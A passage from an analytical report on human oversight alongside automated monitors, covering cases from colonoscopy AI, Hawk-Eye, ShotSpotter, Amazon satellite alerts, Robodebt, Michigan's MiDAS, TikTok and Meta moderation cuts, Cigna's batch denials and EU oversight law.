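A commentary quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025) called the Polish study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. That may be right, but the study has no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, so other changes in those months, such as the mix of patients or the time available for each procedure, could have contributed to the drop. According to Scimex, the researchers stressed the limits of their observational study and called for more research.

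Even if AI caused the drop, "lost skill" is only one explanation. It would be somewhat surprising for experienced doctors to lose an ability within three months. They may have got used to the software directing their attention, and searched less actively when it was off. Or they may have been less motivated in procedures that now seemed to lack a standard tool. Doctors might recover from a new habit after a few days of practice, but would need retraining if they had lost the skill. Budzyń and colleagues are more cautious in their conclusion than in their title, and refer to a negative effect on doctors' behaviour.

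By contrast, an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, interprets other colonoscopy results from Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that doctors can learn from working with the software. Both learning and deskilling are plausible. Software that points out overlooked growths could teach doctors to recognise them, but doctors have less chance to learn if they wait for the software instead of searching first.

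This result is a concern for clinics that try to measure the benefit of AI, even if its cause is uncertain. Suppose doctors with AI find adenomas in 28.4% of patients, the same share as before the clinic bought it. If the clinic now compares procedures with and without AI, it will find rates of 28.4% and 22.4% and conclude that the software adds six percentage points, even though patients are no better off than before the purchase. A company makes the same error, described earlier, when it measures its reviewers' unaided performance only after they have spent months with a monitor.

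Patients may still be better off overall if the software is nearly always on. Numerous trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI, according to Scimex. If we assume, purely for illustration, that AI raises the original detection rate by five points when it is on, and that having used it lowers the rate by six points when it is off, the clinic's overall rate is higher than it was originally as long as it uses AI in more than about 55% of procedures. Loss of skill is a bigger problem where the machine often fails, where staff move to workplaces without it, or where people are supposed to catch what it misses.

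### When the machine arrived

On the discussion site Reddit, volunteers moderate each community, or subreddit, by removing posts that break the rules and dealing with the users who wrote them. He, Hong and Raghu (2025), in *Platform Governance with Algorithm-Based Content Moderation*, studied what happens to volunteers' policing, and to the more supportive work that keeps a community going, when their community introduces a moderation bot. A conference paper on the same question, *The Effects of Machine-powered Platform Governance*, used data from 156 subreddits and found that human moderators did more moderation work after delegating some of it to machines, although there had been some concern that they would contribute less.

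Automated monitoring seems to have added to human review here rather than replaced it, possibly for several reasons. If a bot removes the obvious spam, volunteers may have more time for posts that need judgement. Bots can also create work, because users may ask why their posts were removed. Volunteers who enjoy running a community also have little reason to stop when the dullest part of the job goes away. The result may not apply to paid moderators, because their employer can cut their hours.

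The main doubt is that communities choose whether and when to adopt bots. In an interview with the Wisconsin School of Business, He said that unpaid moderators can burn out quickly and that communities need moderation that can handle large volumes. If moderators turn to bots because their community is growing, their work would probably have increased in the following months anyway. The same problem arose with the open-source projects that adopted AI code review. The number of moderation actions also measures effort, so volunteers could act more often while catching a smaller share of the posts that break the rules.

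### Umpires who can be overruled

Tennis gives a much better measure of accuracy, because the ball lands either in or out and cameras record where. Professional matches already had up to nine line umpires, each watching particular lines, and a chair umpire who could overrule them. In March 2006, the men's tour began letting players challenge calls and have them checked by Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 mm. Each player gets two or three challenges per set and keeps a challenge that succeeds. The stadium screen shows the result to everyone.

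*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares umpires' first calls in 109 matches where calls couldn't be reviewed and 589 where they could. The comparison was possible because Hawk-Eye had recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players were allowed to challenge calls. Umpires made their calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's result, so they couldn't copy it, but they could have taken less care because they knew a review might correct their mistakes.

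There is no sign that umpires became less accurate when their calls could be reviewed. For balls landing within 100 mm of a line, their initial error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, after adjusting for the difficulty of the call and the type of match. That difference isn't statistically significant (standard error 0.8 points), but a large decline in accuracy is unlikely. The error rate fell by 2.3 points for shots during a rally (standard error 1.2) and by roughly zero for serves, which travel almost twice as fast. Umpires may have tried harder to avoid a public reversal, and the extra effort may help only when the ball is slow enough to see properly.

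Umpires changed which mistakes they made. When a ball landed out by less than 20 mm, they became 8.6 percentage points more likely to call it in, from a rate of about 25%. When a ball landed in by less than 20 mm, they became 4.1 points less likely to call it out. The total error rate on the closest serves rose by 7.3 points, although the average for all serves was roughly unchanged.

This is probably because the two mistakes have different consequences for the umpire. If an umpire calls a ball in during a rally and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the point is over and the winner is clear. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball out, play stops and the chair umpire has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, which the players may then argue about. Umpires who want to avoid that argument have a reason to let play continue when in doubt.

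Umpires' behaviour within matches supports this explanation. After a reversal, their later close calls shifted away from the mistake they had just made. The shift was 8.9 points larger per reversal when the mistake had been to call a good ball out. The comparison is between calls in the same match, so differences between tournaments don't affect it, but players choose which calls to challenge.

The table shows the result for all calls within 100 mm of a line, without statistical adjustment.

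| Per 100 close calls | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Out balls that umpires first called in | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| In balls that umpires first called out | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Mistakes corrected after a challenge | – | 3.5 |
| Mistakes left uncorrected | 13.9 | 9.0 |

Machine review reduced uncorrected mistakes by about 4.9 per 100 close calls. Corrections account for 3.5 of these. Umpires making fewer mistakes accounts for the other 1.4, though that 1.4 could be due to chance. Most mistakes still stood, because the near-perfect machine corrected a call only when a player asked. Players got 34% of mistaken "in" calls and 22% of mistaken "out" calls reversed.

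Whether the change in umpires' behaviour is good depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Almog and colleagues calculate that if both kinds are equally harmful and corrections cost nothing, the tour could justify spending 32% more on Hawk-Eye than if umpires had kept making the same mistakes as before. But if a mistaken "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call, Hawk-Eye is less valuable than it would have been had umpires not changed. The Scottish screening simulations assumed that people would make the same decisions under a new arrangement. The tennis results suggest that this assumption can make a monitor look either better or worse than it is.

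An organisation could easily create the same kind of incentive by accident. If a monitor re-examines only the work that reviewers approve, and managers see every approval it overturns, a cautious reviewer will start rejecting more good work. The monitor's records wouldn't show this, because it doesn't check rejected work.

The main weakness of the tennis study is that tournaments did not adopt review at random, and nearly all the matches without it came earlier. Almog and colleagues measure the shift as the change in errors just outside the line minus the change just inside it. The shift is 14.5 points in the full sample but 10.2 points in the smaller sample of tournaments observed both with and without review, where it could be due to chance (p = 0.15). They also don't know which umpire made which call, though a senior official told them that training, instructions and the pool of umpires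 hadn't changed much. They mention early research on a similar challenge system that Major League Baseball introduced in 2026, which also found that umpires adjust their decisions under pressure from challenges.

Reddit's moderators and tennis umpires did not do less work in response to automated monitoring, whereas attention fell in some of the experiments described earlier. Reddit's volunteers had more work than they could handle, and umpires' mistakes appeared on a stadium screen. A reviewer who approves code alone, with a monitor as backup and nobody counting the misses, has neither of these reasons to keep up the effort.

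### When alerts met limited responders

Someone usually has to act on a monitor's alert, which probably takes them away from other work. In Chicago, the monitor is ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire and estimates where it came from. A person at the company checks each detection before passing it to the police. Previously the police relied mainly on residents calling 911. By one estimate, people report only about 12% of gunfire, so the sensors covered much that nobody had been reporting.

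In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares (2026) used the staggered rollout to study how police responded to calls unrelated to gunfire. For these calls, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13% later, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9%.

According to a 2024 draft of the paper, the city installed the sensors in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018, starting with those that had the most gun violence. Topper and Ferrazares used data from 2016 to 2022 to compare response times before and after installation with those in districts without sensors. They looked at the most urgent category of 911 calls, for which the average wait was about five minutes for a dispatch and 13 minutes for an arrival. The sensors added about one minute to the dispatch time and nearly two minutes to the arrival time.

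The sensors led to about 70 dispatches a day across the city, which roughly doubled the number of gunfire reports that needed a rapid response. Each investigation took about 20 minutes and involved three or four officers on average, for a total of about 75 hours of police time a day. Dispatchers had to give these alerts the same priority as the most urgent 911 calls, and the same officers responded to both.

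The sensors slowed the police more when officers were scarce, as expected if alerts cause delays by using up officers' time. On days when a district had more officer hours than its median, the sensors increased dispatch times by 14% and arrival times by 8%. On days with fewer hours, the increases were 27% and 17%. Between 7 a.m. and 3 p.m., when there were far fewer alerts, the effect on arrival times was close to zero.

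Using only days after installation, Topper and Ferrazares also estimated that each additional alert in a district added six seconds to the average dispatch time and eight to the average arrival time. Districts with sensors had about six alerts a day, so this would explain delays of 36 and 48 seconds, roughly half of the total delays. Either the delay per alert isn't constant, or something else that arrived with the sensors also slowed the police.

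Topper and Ferrazares's estimates barely changed when they controlled for each of two other changes that could have affected the results. Chicago opened new data centres for its police districts an average of 73 days apart from the sensors, and it introduced body cameras during the same period. Arrival times are also missing for about 45% of calls, probably because officers often don't report reaching the scene. Dispatch times are complete, so the finding that dispatchers took longer to find a free officer is more reliable.

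Police reach gunfire faster with ShotSpotter sensors, according to research in Chicago and Kansas City summarised in an abstract from the US Office of Justice Programs. But Topper and Ferrazares found no significant change in total gun arrests, solved gun crimes or gun victims in Chicago. The fall in arrests after 911 calls came entirely from calls unrelated to guns. Police also took about 69 seconds longer to respond to medical emergencies, which could matter because ambulance crews may have to wait for the police if a scene is unsafe.

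Chicago turned the sensors off in September 2024, which created a second natural experiment. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that responses to urgent calls unrelated to gunshots became 4.2 minutes faster in areas that used to have sensors. This would be strong confirmation, but SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, disputes it in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*. The company argues that responses also improved in areas that never had sensors, and that the report compares a slow summer with a fast winter. It also points out that the large relative improvement appeared only in December, three months after the shutdown.

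SoundThinking has an obvious interest, but its objections are reasonable. Still, the monthly figures it quotes from the UChicago project's data leave something to explain. From March to August 2024, areas with sensors were on average about 0.7 minutes slower than the others, and from October to February they were about 1.7 minutes faster. That is a relative improvement of 2.4 minutes after removing citywide changes. The seasons could account for all of it, for instance if these areas always have busier summers. Comparing the same months in earlier years would help settle this. Until someone does that, the rollout is much better evidence than the shutdown.

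### Satellite alerts in the Amazon

Brazil's environmental police, Ibama, also had too few people for the area they had to watch. The Brazilian Amazon covers about 4.2 million square kilometres, and most forest clearing there is illegal. In the early 2000s, Ibama decided where to send officers based mostly on its own intelligence and anonymous hotline tips, and officers often arrived too late to catch anyone. In 2004, the government introduced DETER, a system that compares satellite images over time and issues alerts giving the location of forest loss.

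The satellite can't see through clouds, so cloud cover reduces the number of alerts regardless of how much clearing is going on below. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) uses this gap to measure how enforcement affects deforestation. Simply comparing places with more and less enforcement would be misleading, because officers go where people are cutting down trees. But if clouds keep officers away from a municipality and it then loses more forest, the absence of officers is a likely cause.

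Assunção and colleagues analysed 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016, using the number of deforestation fines as a sign of officers' presence. A 10-percentage-point increase in a municipality's cloud cover reduced fines in the same year by 5.6%. The following year's cloud cover had no significant relationship with fines, as one would expect if clouds were affecting enforcement and were not just more common in places that officers avoid anyway. They estimated that increasing enforcement by half would reduce deforestation the next year by 25%.

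Clouds also bring rain, which could affect clearing directly. Assunção and colleagues controlled for rainfall and temperature, and compared each municipality with itself over time. They measured deforestation with a different satellite system that takes sharper images in the dry season, and adjusted for areas it couldn't see. These steps address the most obvious problems, but the result still depends on clouds having no effect on clearing except through monitoring. The link between clouds and fines also barely meets the usual statistical standard for strength, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

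The researchers also simulated forest loss with less enforcement. The Amazon lost 69,500 square kilometres of forest from 2007 to 2016. They estimate that it would have lost 279,000 if fines had stayed at their level before the satellite alerts, and 338,000 with no enforcement. By these estimates, the old level of enforcement would have saved about 59,000 square kilometres, and the increase after 2004 saved more than three times as much.

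I would put much less weight on the simulation than on the cloud comparison.

It extrapolates from the moderate changes that clouds cause to the loss of most or all fines. It also attributes the whole increase in fines to the satellite alerts, although the government introduced the alerts as part of a wider plan against deforestation, and some of the increase might have happened without them.

The satellite alerts may have benefits beyond protecting forests. Araujo, Possebom and Setti (2025) used the same variation in cloud cover and found that the enforcement these alerts made possible significantly reduced homicides in the region.

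### What the responders would otherwise have done

Alerts in both places sent a limited number of officers to offences that they would probably have missed. The results differ largely because of the work the officers would otherwise have done. When Chicago officers investigate a gunshot alert, somebody who has already called for urgent help may have to wait. Without satellite alerts, Ibama officers would be searching on tips and guesswork, which often led them to clearings that the culprits had abandoned.

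The offences also differ in how long offenders stay at the scene. A gunman can leave within seconds, and officers who search the area may find nothing. People who clear forest usually want the land, so they or their equipment are likely to be there for some time. Officers who arrive during the clearing can seize or destroy a tractor, a far more serious penalty than a fine the offender may never pay. Faster detection was therefore more useful in the Amazon, even though officers arrived days or weeks after a satellite alert and only minutes after a gunshot alert.

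The Amazon alerts may have had a hidden downside like Chicago's. If officers stay away from a cloudy municipality, some of them presumably go to a clear one. The cloud comparison shows that forests fare worse where officers don't go, so places the satellite couldn't observe may have lost protection they would have had under the old system. Total protection could still improve a lot, because visits based on alerts are more productive. But the study compares municipalities with each other, so it can't directly measure how much of the gain in one place came from a loss in another.

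An alert is worth answering if the responder's time does more good there than in the work it displaces. When responders have time to spare, even a fairly unproductive alert is worth checking. When they are busy, the alert has to do more good than the next item in the queue, and false alarms delay other work. A rough calculation for Chicago shows how often alerts would have to lead to arrests to make up for those lost elsewhere. Each district averaged 73 urgent 911 dispatches a day, of which about 3% led to an arrest. If the 12 districts with sensors were typical, a 9% fall in that rate means about 2.4 fewer arrests a day. To offset that, about 3.4% of the 70 daily alerts would have to lead to an arrest.

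That is a modest threshold, close to the arrest rate for ordinary urgent calls. The lack of any clear rise in gun arrests suggests that the alerts didn't reach it. Arrests are a narrow measure, though, because finding a wounded person in time is more valuable than most arrests. Topper and Ferrazares recommend that cities add officers or reassign duties when they introduce a technology that needs so much staff time. A city could also let dispatchers rank an unconfirmed alert below a caller in danger. This would cost nothing, but the city would lose some of the speed it bought the sensors for.

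## Organisations that cut human checks, and laws that require them

Chicago's police still had to answer every gunshot alert, and tennis umpires still made every first call, but a manager can also let a machine's finding take effect without human review. Two benefit agencies did this in the 2010s, one in Australia and one in Michigan, and the inquiries and lawsuits that followed left a detailed record. Both agencies were looking for people who had received money they weren't entitled to, so a false alarm led to a demand for repayment.

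### Robodebt

Many Australian benefits depend on what the recipient earns each fortnight. Recipients report those earnings, and the tax office separately has a record of their annual income. The Department of Human Services compared the two to find people who had reported too little. At first, an officer investigated a mismatch, often by asking the employer for payroll records, to work out whether the department had paid too much. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the department had enough staff to do this for only about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year.

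Robodebt, as the new scheme became known, took officers out of most cases. The department told recipients about the mismatch and asked them to explain it. If they didn't reply or couldn't supply the details, the software divided their annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight. If this average differed from what they had reported, the software automatically raised a debt, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel* describes.

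Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses the job, and then claims benefits for six months while truthfully reporting no income. Averaged over the year, the earnings come to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would count A$13,000 as undeclared earnings during the six months on benefits.

By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, about the number of cases officers had previously investigated in a year, according to Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, a political party's account, says the scheme claimed A$1.7 billion from 453,000 people, while Information Age counts 526,000 people who received notices. The government had hoped to save A$1.5 billion, but after refunds and other expenses the scheme had a net cost of A$565 million, a figure the Australian Greens attribute to the Royal Commission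 that investigated it. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the Commission's verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The scheme handed the checking to the recipients. An officer could demand records from an employer, but a recipient had to find old payslips, sometimes from a business that no longer existed. The loss of officers also removed a limit on the damage. Officers had time to investigate only about 20,000 people a year, so they could not have wronged more than that even if every one of them had been careless.

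APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, summarises the Commission's finding that the scheme gave inaccurate results and broke the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income. Having an officer approve each debt would not have made the averaged debts accurate or lawful. The useful part of the officer's old job was finding out what the person had earned in each fortnight. The government eventually reduced to zero every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging.

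### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment benefit claims, a job its staff had previously done. Bridge Michigan reports that the system was designed without human oversight. A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). When a claimant's records didn't match an employer's, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire. It issued a finding of fraud if the claimant didn't reply within ten days or gave an answer that it treated as a sign of dishonesty. The agency could then demand the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount.

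According to Government Technology, the software rechecked claims from as early as 2007. Some claimants had presumably moved or stopped checking their accounts, and the software counted their failure to respond against them.

Staff had some involvement in part of the cases, which allows a comparison that Robodebt doesn't offer. The agency later re-examined both groups.

| Fraud findings | Re-examined | Overturned | Share overturned |
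|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |

The first row comes from a union newspaper article, Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. The second comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which gives an interim count made after the agency had reviewed about half of some 28,000 cases.

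Findings that involved staff were wrong about half as often, but staff review probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If the software had sent staff the same mix of cases that it decided alone, 93 in every 100 would have been false accusations. To reach an error rate of 47.5%, staff would have had to reject more than nine in ten of the false accusations while keeping all the true ones. People that good at spotting false accusations would hardly have let so many others through. It seems more likely that the cases reaching staff contained more real fraud to begin with, for instance because these claimants had answered the questionnaire.

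In 72% of the reversals, the reason was that the agency had originally averaged a claimant's wages over a quarter, much as Robodebt averaged income over a year. The staff on these cases apparently relied on the same averages as the software, so neither checked what the claimant earned each week. This is a simple case of the shared blind spot described in the models of double checking.

Michigan ended fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, and trained staff now investigate and decide cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) announced a settlement that made those practices binding.

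We can't tell from these two cases how often such cuts go wrong. Governments hold inquiries when many people complain, so an agency that drops a human step without trouble rarely gets one. Suppose 100 agencies automate their checks and ten do it badly. If inquiries examine five of the bad cases and one of the others, five out of six published cases will be failures, although the true rate is one in ten. Inquiries also mostly find false accusations, because people wrongly flagged for fraud know about it and have reason to object, while nobody complains when the system misses a fraudster.

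Robodebt and MiDAS are good evidence of how removing people can cause harm, but they give almost no indication of how likely that harm is. The Swedish screening trial is a useful contrast because its researchers committed to publishing before they knew the result. The trial removed nearly half of the human readings without a rise in missed cancers.

### Moderators at TikTok and Meta

At social media companies, software already made most removals, and paid moderators handled what it missed or couldn't settle. Unlike Reddit's volunteer moderators, they work for companies that can end their contracts.

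In August 2025, TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, according to Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026). It followed with about 300 job cuts in Dublin in July 2026. A month later, it cut 250 jobs in the United States and said it would close its Nashville office, according to Begeek's *TikTok réduit ses équipes de modération aux États-Unis* (2026).

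TikTok defends these cuts partly by saying that automated systems already do nearly all the moderation. It removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection. In *Moderarea postărilor pe TikTok se schimbă radical*, Moise (2026) writes that TikTok also claims 99% of AI removals happened before any user reported the video, and promises hundreds of new specialist jobs in Dublin.

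Former moderators reply that the software makes many mistakes. One said systems had mistaken a hand held in the shape of a gun for a real weapon, and stains on a wall for blood. He also said the systems handled coded messages poorly, such as emoji combinations that users choose to get past the filters. Lynda Ouazar, who spent three years as a moderator, told Elton that human moderators protect the public from what the software lets through.

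The 97% figure doesn't settle this argument because it is a share of removals, and harmful videos that nobody finds aren't counted. If TikTok dismissed all its moderators and stopped finding the videos that only they catch, the figure would rise to 100%. The remaining 3% comes to as many as 5.6 million videos in three months, or about 60,000 a day, and is likely to include the harder cases.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, makes the stronger claim that its newer systems do better than people. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy them wherever they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and would rely less on outside contractors. In early tests, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. People would still make the riskiest decisions,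 such as those on appeals against account closures and reports to the police.

By June 2026, language models had taken over about half of the requests that used to go to Meta's human reviewers, and the company planned to pass 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The report put the savings at billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the motive and said its models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations.

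If those figures are right, replacing people raised total oversight slightly. A model that got 8.7 posts in 100 wrong would replace a reviewer who got ten wrong. However, the figures come from Meta's own tests, and the change could have harmed some groups of users even if the average improved. Employees quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) say that the systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get a wrong decision fixed. They describe "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff.

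Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, logged 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times as many per month. But the count may have risen because the group became better known, and we don't know how many of the takedowns were mistakes.

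Meta trains its models on past decisions by human reviewers. As it loses reviewers, it gets fewer new human decisions, which it would need to teach a model about new kinds of abuse and to check whether the model still outperforms people.

### Risk reviews for new products

Meta has also automated a check on its own staff. Reviewers used to assess whether a planned product change might violate users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. People did nearly all of this work, and an update couldn't go out until they approved it. They therefore had the authority that human review requires, though their approval didn't guarantee that the review was thorough.

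*Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) draws on internal documents to describe Meta's new process for assessing product risks. The product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks it has identified and the conditions the team must meet. The team then confirms for itself that it has met them. A person outside the team reviews the project only in some cases, such as when it involves a new kind of risk or when the team asks. Meta expected to automate up to 90% of assessments this way.

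Meta says it automates only low-risk decisions, keeps human experts for "novel and complex issues" and audits the system's decisions. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, said the aim was to simplify decision-making. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought automation could reduce duplicated work, provided that people check the system. However, the documents show that Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people, which do not seem low-risk.

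The most convincing criticism is that product managers and engineers at Meta now choose whether to ask for a review that could delay them. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, pointed out that most of them aren't privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how fast they launch. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, from the privacy campaign group EPIC, adds that a risk assessment draws on several kinds of expertise, including legal, ethical and security knowledge.

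In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 people from its privacy and risk teams. Protti wrote in a memo, quoted in Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, that with automation "we don't need as many roles". So Meta used at least some of the time saved to cut staff rather than to review projects more closely. If it had kept the same reviewers, automating 90% of assessments would have given them ten times as long for each remaining project, which could have improved those reviews.

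### Automation or cost

A company with an AI monitor may lay off reviewers for unrelated reasons. Layoffs count as substitution only if the company would have kept the reviewers without the monitor.

Meta's risk teams are the clearest case, because management moved a specific task to a machine and cited that as the reason for the cuts. The memo is still imperfect evidence, since technical progress is a more flattering explanation for layoffs than a need to save money. The reduction in Meta's outside moderators is nearly as clear. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the same plan, under which AI would do work that Meta had paid companies such as Accenture to do.

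The cuts among Meta's own employees are harder to interpret. Paul (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, reports on a project in which executives considered shrinking many teams by as much as 60% and having AI do much of the daily work. In May 2026 Meta laid off 10% of its employees, hours after cancelling a second round planned for November. By then, internal data suggested that AI agents weren't raising productivity as much as the company had hoped. Meta says the project was about cutting costs, creating new team structures and moving staff to priority areas. So Meta may have cut some jobs because managers expected AI to do the work, whether or not it could.

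The 10% is roughly what an average team lost. If some moderation teams lost half their people, general cost cutting probably doesn't explain all of it. But the employees who talk to a newspaper may well come from the teams that lost the most people.

TikTok's case is the weakest. Lo reports in *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* that the company didn't attribute the July 2026 cuts to AI moderation. It said it was reorganising and concentrating staff in a few hubs. In the same week, more than 450 people reportedly lost their jobs in the technology unit of its Indonesian shopping business, which has little to do with moderating videos. TikTok looks more like a company saving money than one replacing moderators with software, although a company that trusts its software may be more willing to save money by cutting moderators.

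### What European law requires

European law requires some human involvement in certain decisions, however good the machine is.

| Provision | Requirement | Applies |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Bars decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rest solely on automated processing, with exceptions | Since May 2018 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Qualified staff must supervise a platform's decisions on users' complaints, which can't be solely automated | Since August 2023 for the largest platforms and February 2024 for others |
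| AI Act, Article 14 | Developers must build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively | From December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |

Article 22 of the GDPR has wide exceptions. An organisation can fully automate a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the result. European data protection authorities have said in guidance that token human involvement isn't enough to take a decision outside the article, and that the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that an automated credit score can itself count as the automated decision if a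 lender draws strongly on it, even when an employee of the lender formally decides.

Under Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act, a platform can take down a post automatically, and no person has to look at it unless the user complains. Meta could therefore automate nearly all of its first decisions in Europe and still comply, as long as it kept enough qualified people to handle complaints.

The same Act requires platforms to publish figures on automated moderation, including its estimated error rate, and on how many complaints they received and how many succeeded. The largest platforms must also report how many moderators they have for each EU language. In the first reports, from late 2023, TikTok listed 6,125 moderators for the EU and X listed 2,294, according to Reuters. X had cut its staff heavily after Elon Musk bought it in 2022, before language models took over much moderation anywhere,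 so a low number of moderators isn't by itself evidence that machines replaced them.

Using successful complaints to measure errors can make automated removals look far more accurate than they are. Suppose a platform automatically removes a million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly. If one in ten of the wronged users complains and staff reverse 80% of those removals, the platform will report 4,000 reversals. Dividing that by the number of removals would give an error rate of 0.4% instead of 5%. If the platform halved the time staff spent on each complaint and they missed more errors as a result, the apparent error rate would fall.

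Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring that human oversight be effective. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. For most remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

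These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". They now start in December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits, and in August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Content moderation and code review aren't on the high-risk list. For covered systems, the Act sets no minimum review time per case and no share of errors that the overseer must catch.

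### Is a signature a review?

In 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong of ProPublica described how Cigna, an American health insurer, refused certain claims. Software checked whether each test or procedure was on Cigna's list of those appropriate for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, a company doctor signed the denial, often in a batch and without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, taking an average of 1.2 seconds for each.

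That comes to about 100 hours of work. If the doctors had spent one minute on each claim, they would have needed 5,000 hours, which is the full-time work of about 15 people over those two months.

Cigna replied that the process was a simple way to speed up payment for common procedures and did not involve AI. It also said that nobody went without care, because patients had already received their treatment. Some of those patients were billed. A better defence is that a doctor could examine the rule carefully once and then apply it to thousands of identical claims. If a test is never justified for a particular diagnosis, opening each file adds nothing. But the doctor has then reviewed the rule and not the claims, so someone needs to read a sample of files to find the patients for whom the rule is wrong.

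Cigna's doctors had the authority to decide each claim, but nobody can inspect a medical claim in 1.2 seconds. The records still showed human review of every claim. A developer who approves a coding agent's actions out of habit leaves the same kind of record.

### Green's objection to human oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that a human be free to overrule the algorithm, and some require that the human's involvement be meaningful. All of them depend on people being able to tell when the algorithm is wrong, but research Green reviews suggests that they mostly can't. People defer to bad advice, override good advice, and sometimes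 make the outcome less fair when they intervene.

Green concludes that the policies don't give the protection they promise. He also concludes that they make it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they shouldn't use, because an official can answer any criticism by pointing to the person in charge. When something goes wrong, the blame then falls on a front-line worker rather than on the agency that bought the system or the company that sold it. Green wants agencies to show in advance that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the proposed human oversight works in practice. The public could then review the evidence and approve or reject the plan.

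Michigan's record supports much of this. Staff took part in thousands of fraud findings, and almost half of those the agency re-examined were wrong, mostly because of an averaging method that staff hadn't corrected. If staff had been involved in every case from the start, the state could have claimed human oversight, and the scandal might have taken longer to emerge.

However, the evidence that people can't oversee algorithms isn't strong enough to support Green's argument. In the fact-checking experiment, people who judged only the statements the AI was unsure about improved on its accuracy, and software helped the arbiters in the Scottish screening clinic find cancers that routine reading had missed. People seem able to add something when they see a manageable number of difficult cases and have information the machine lacks, but much less able to when they have to approve everything.

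Another reply is that people do more than correct errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a human may be there to preserve a person's dignity, to take responsibility or to slow the process down, and that lawmakers should say which of these purposes they intend. For example, a rule that an officer must handle every Robodebt debt would have slowed the scheme to the rate at which officers could process debts, even if they never caught a mistake. Green could answer that a limit on the number of notices would do this at lower cost and more openly.

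The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is also hard to test. Robodebt and MiDAS decided most cases without human review, so governments don't always need that reassurance. To know whether such rules encourage adoption, we would have to find systems that an agency would have abandoned without the promise of a human reviewer, and agencies rarely record such reasoning.

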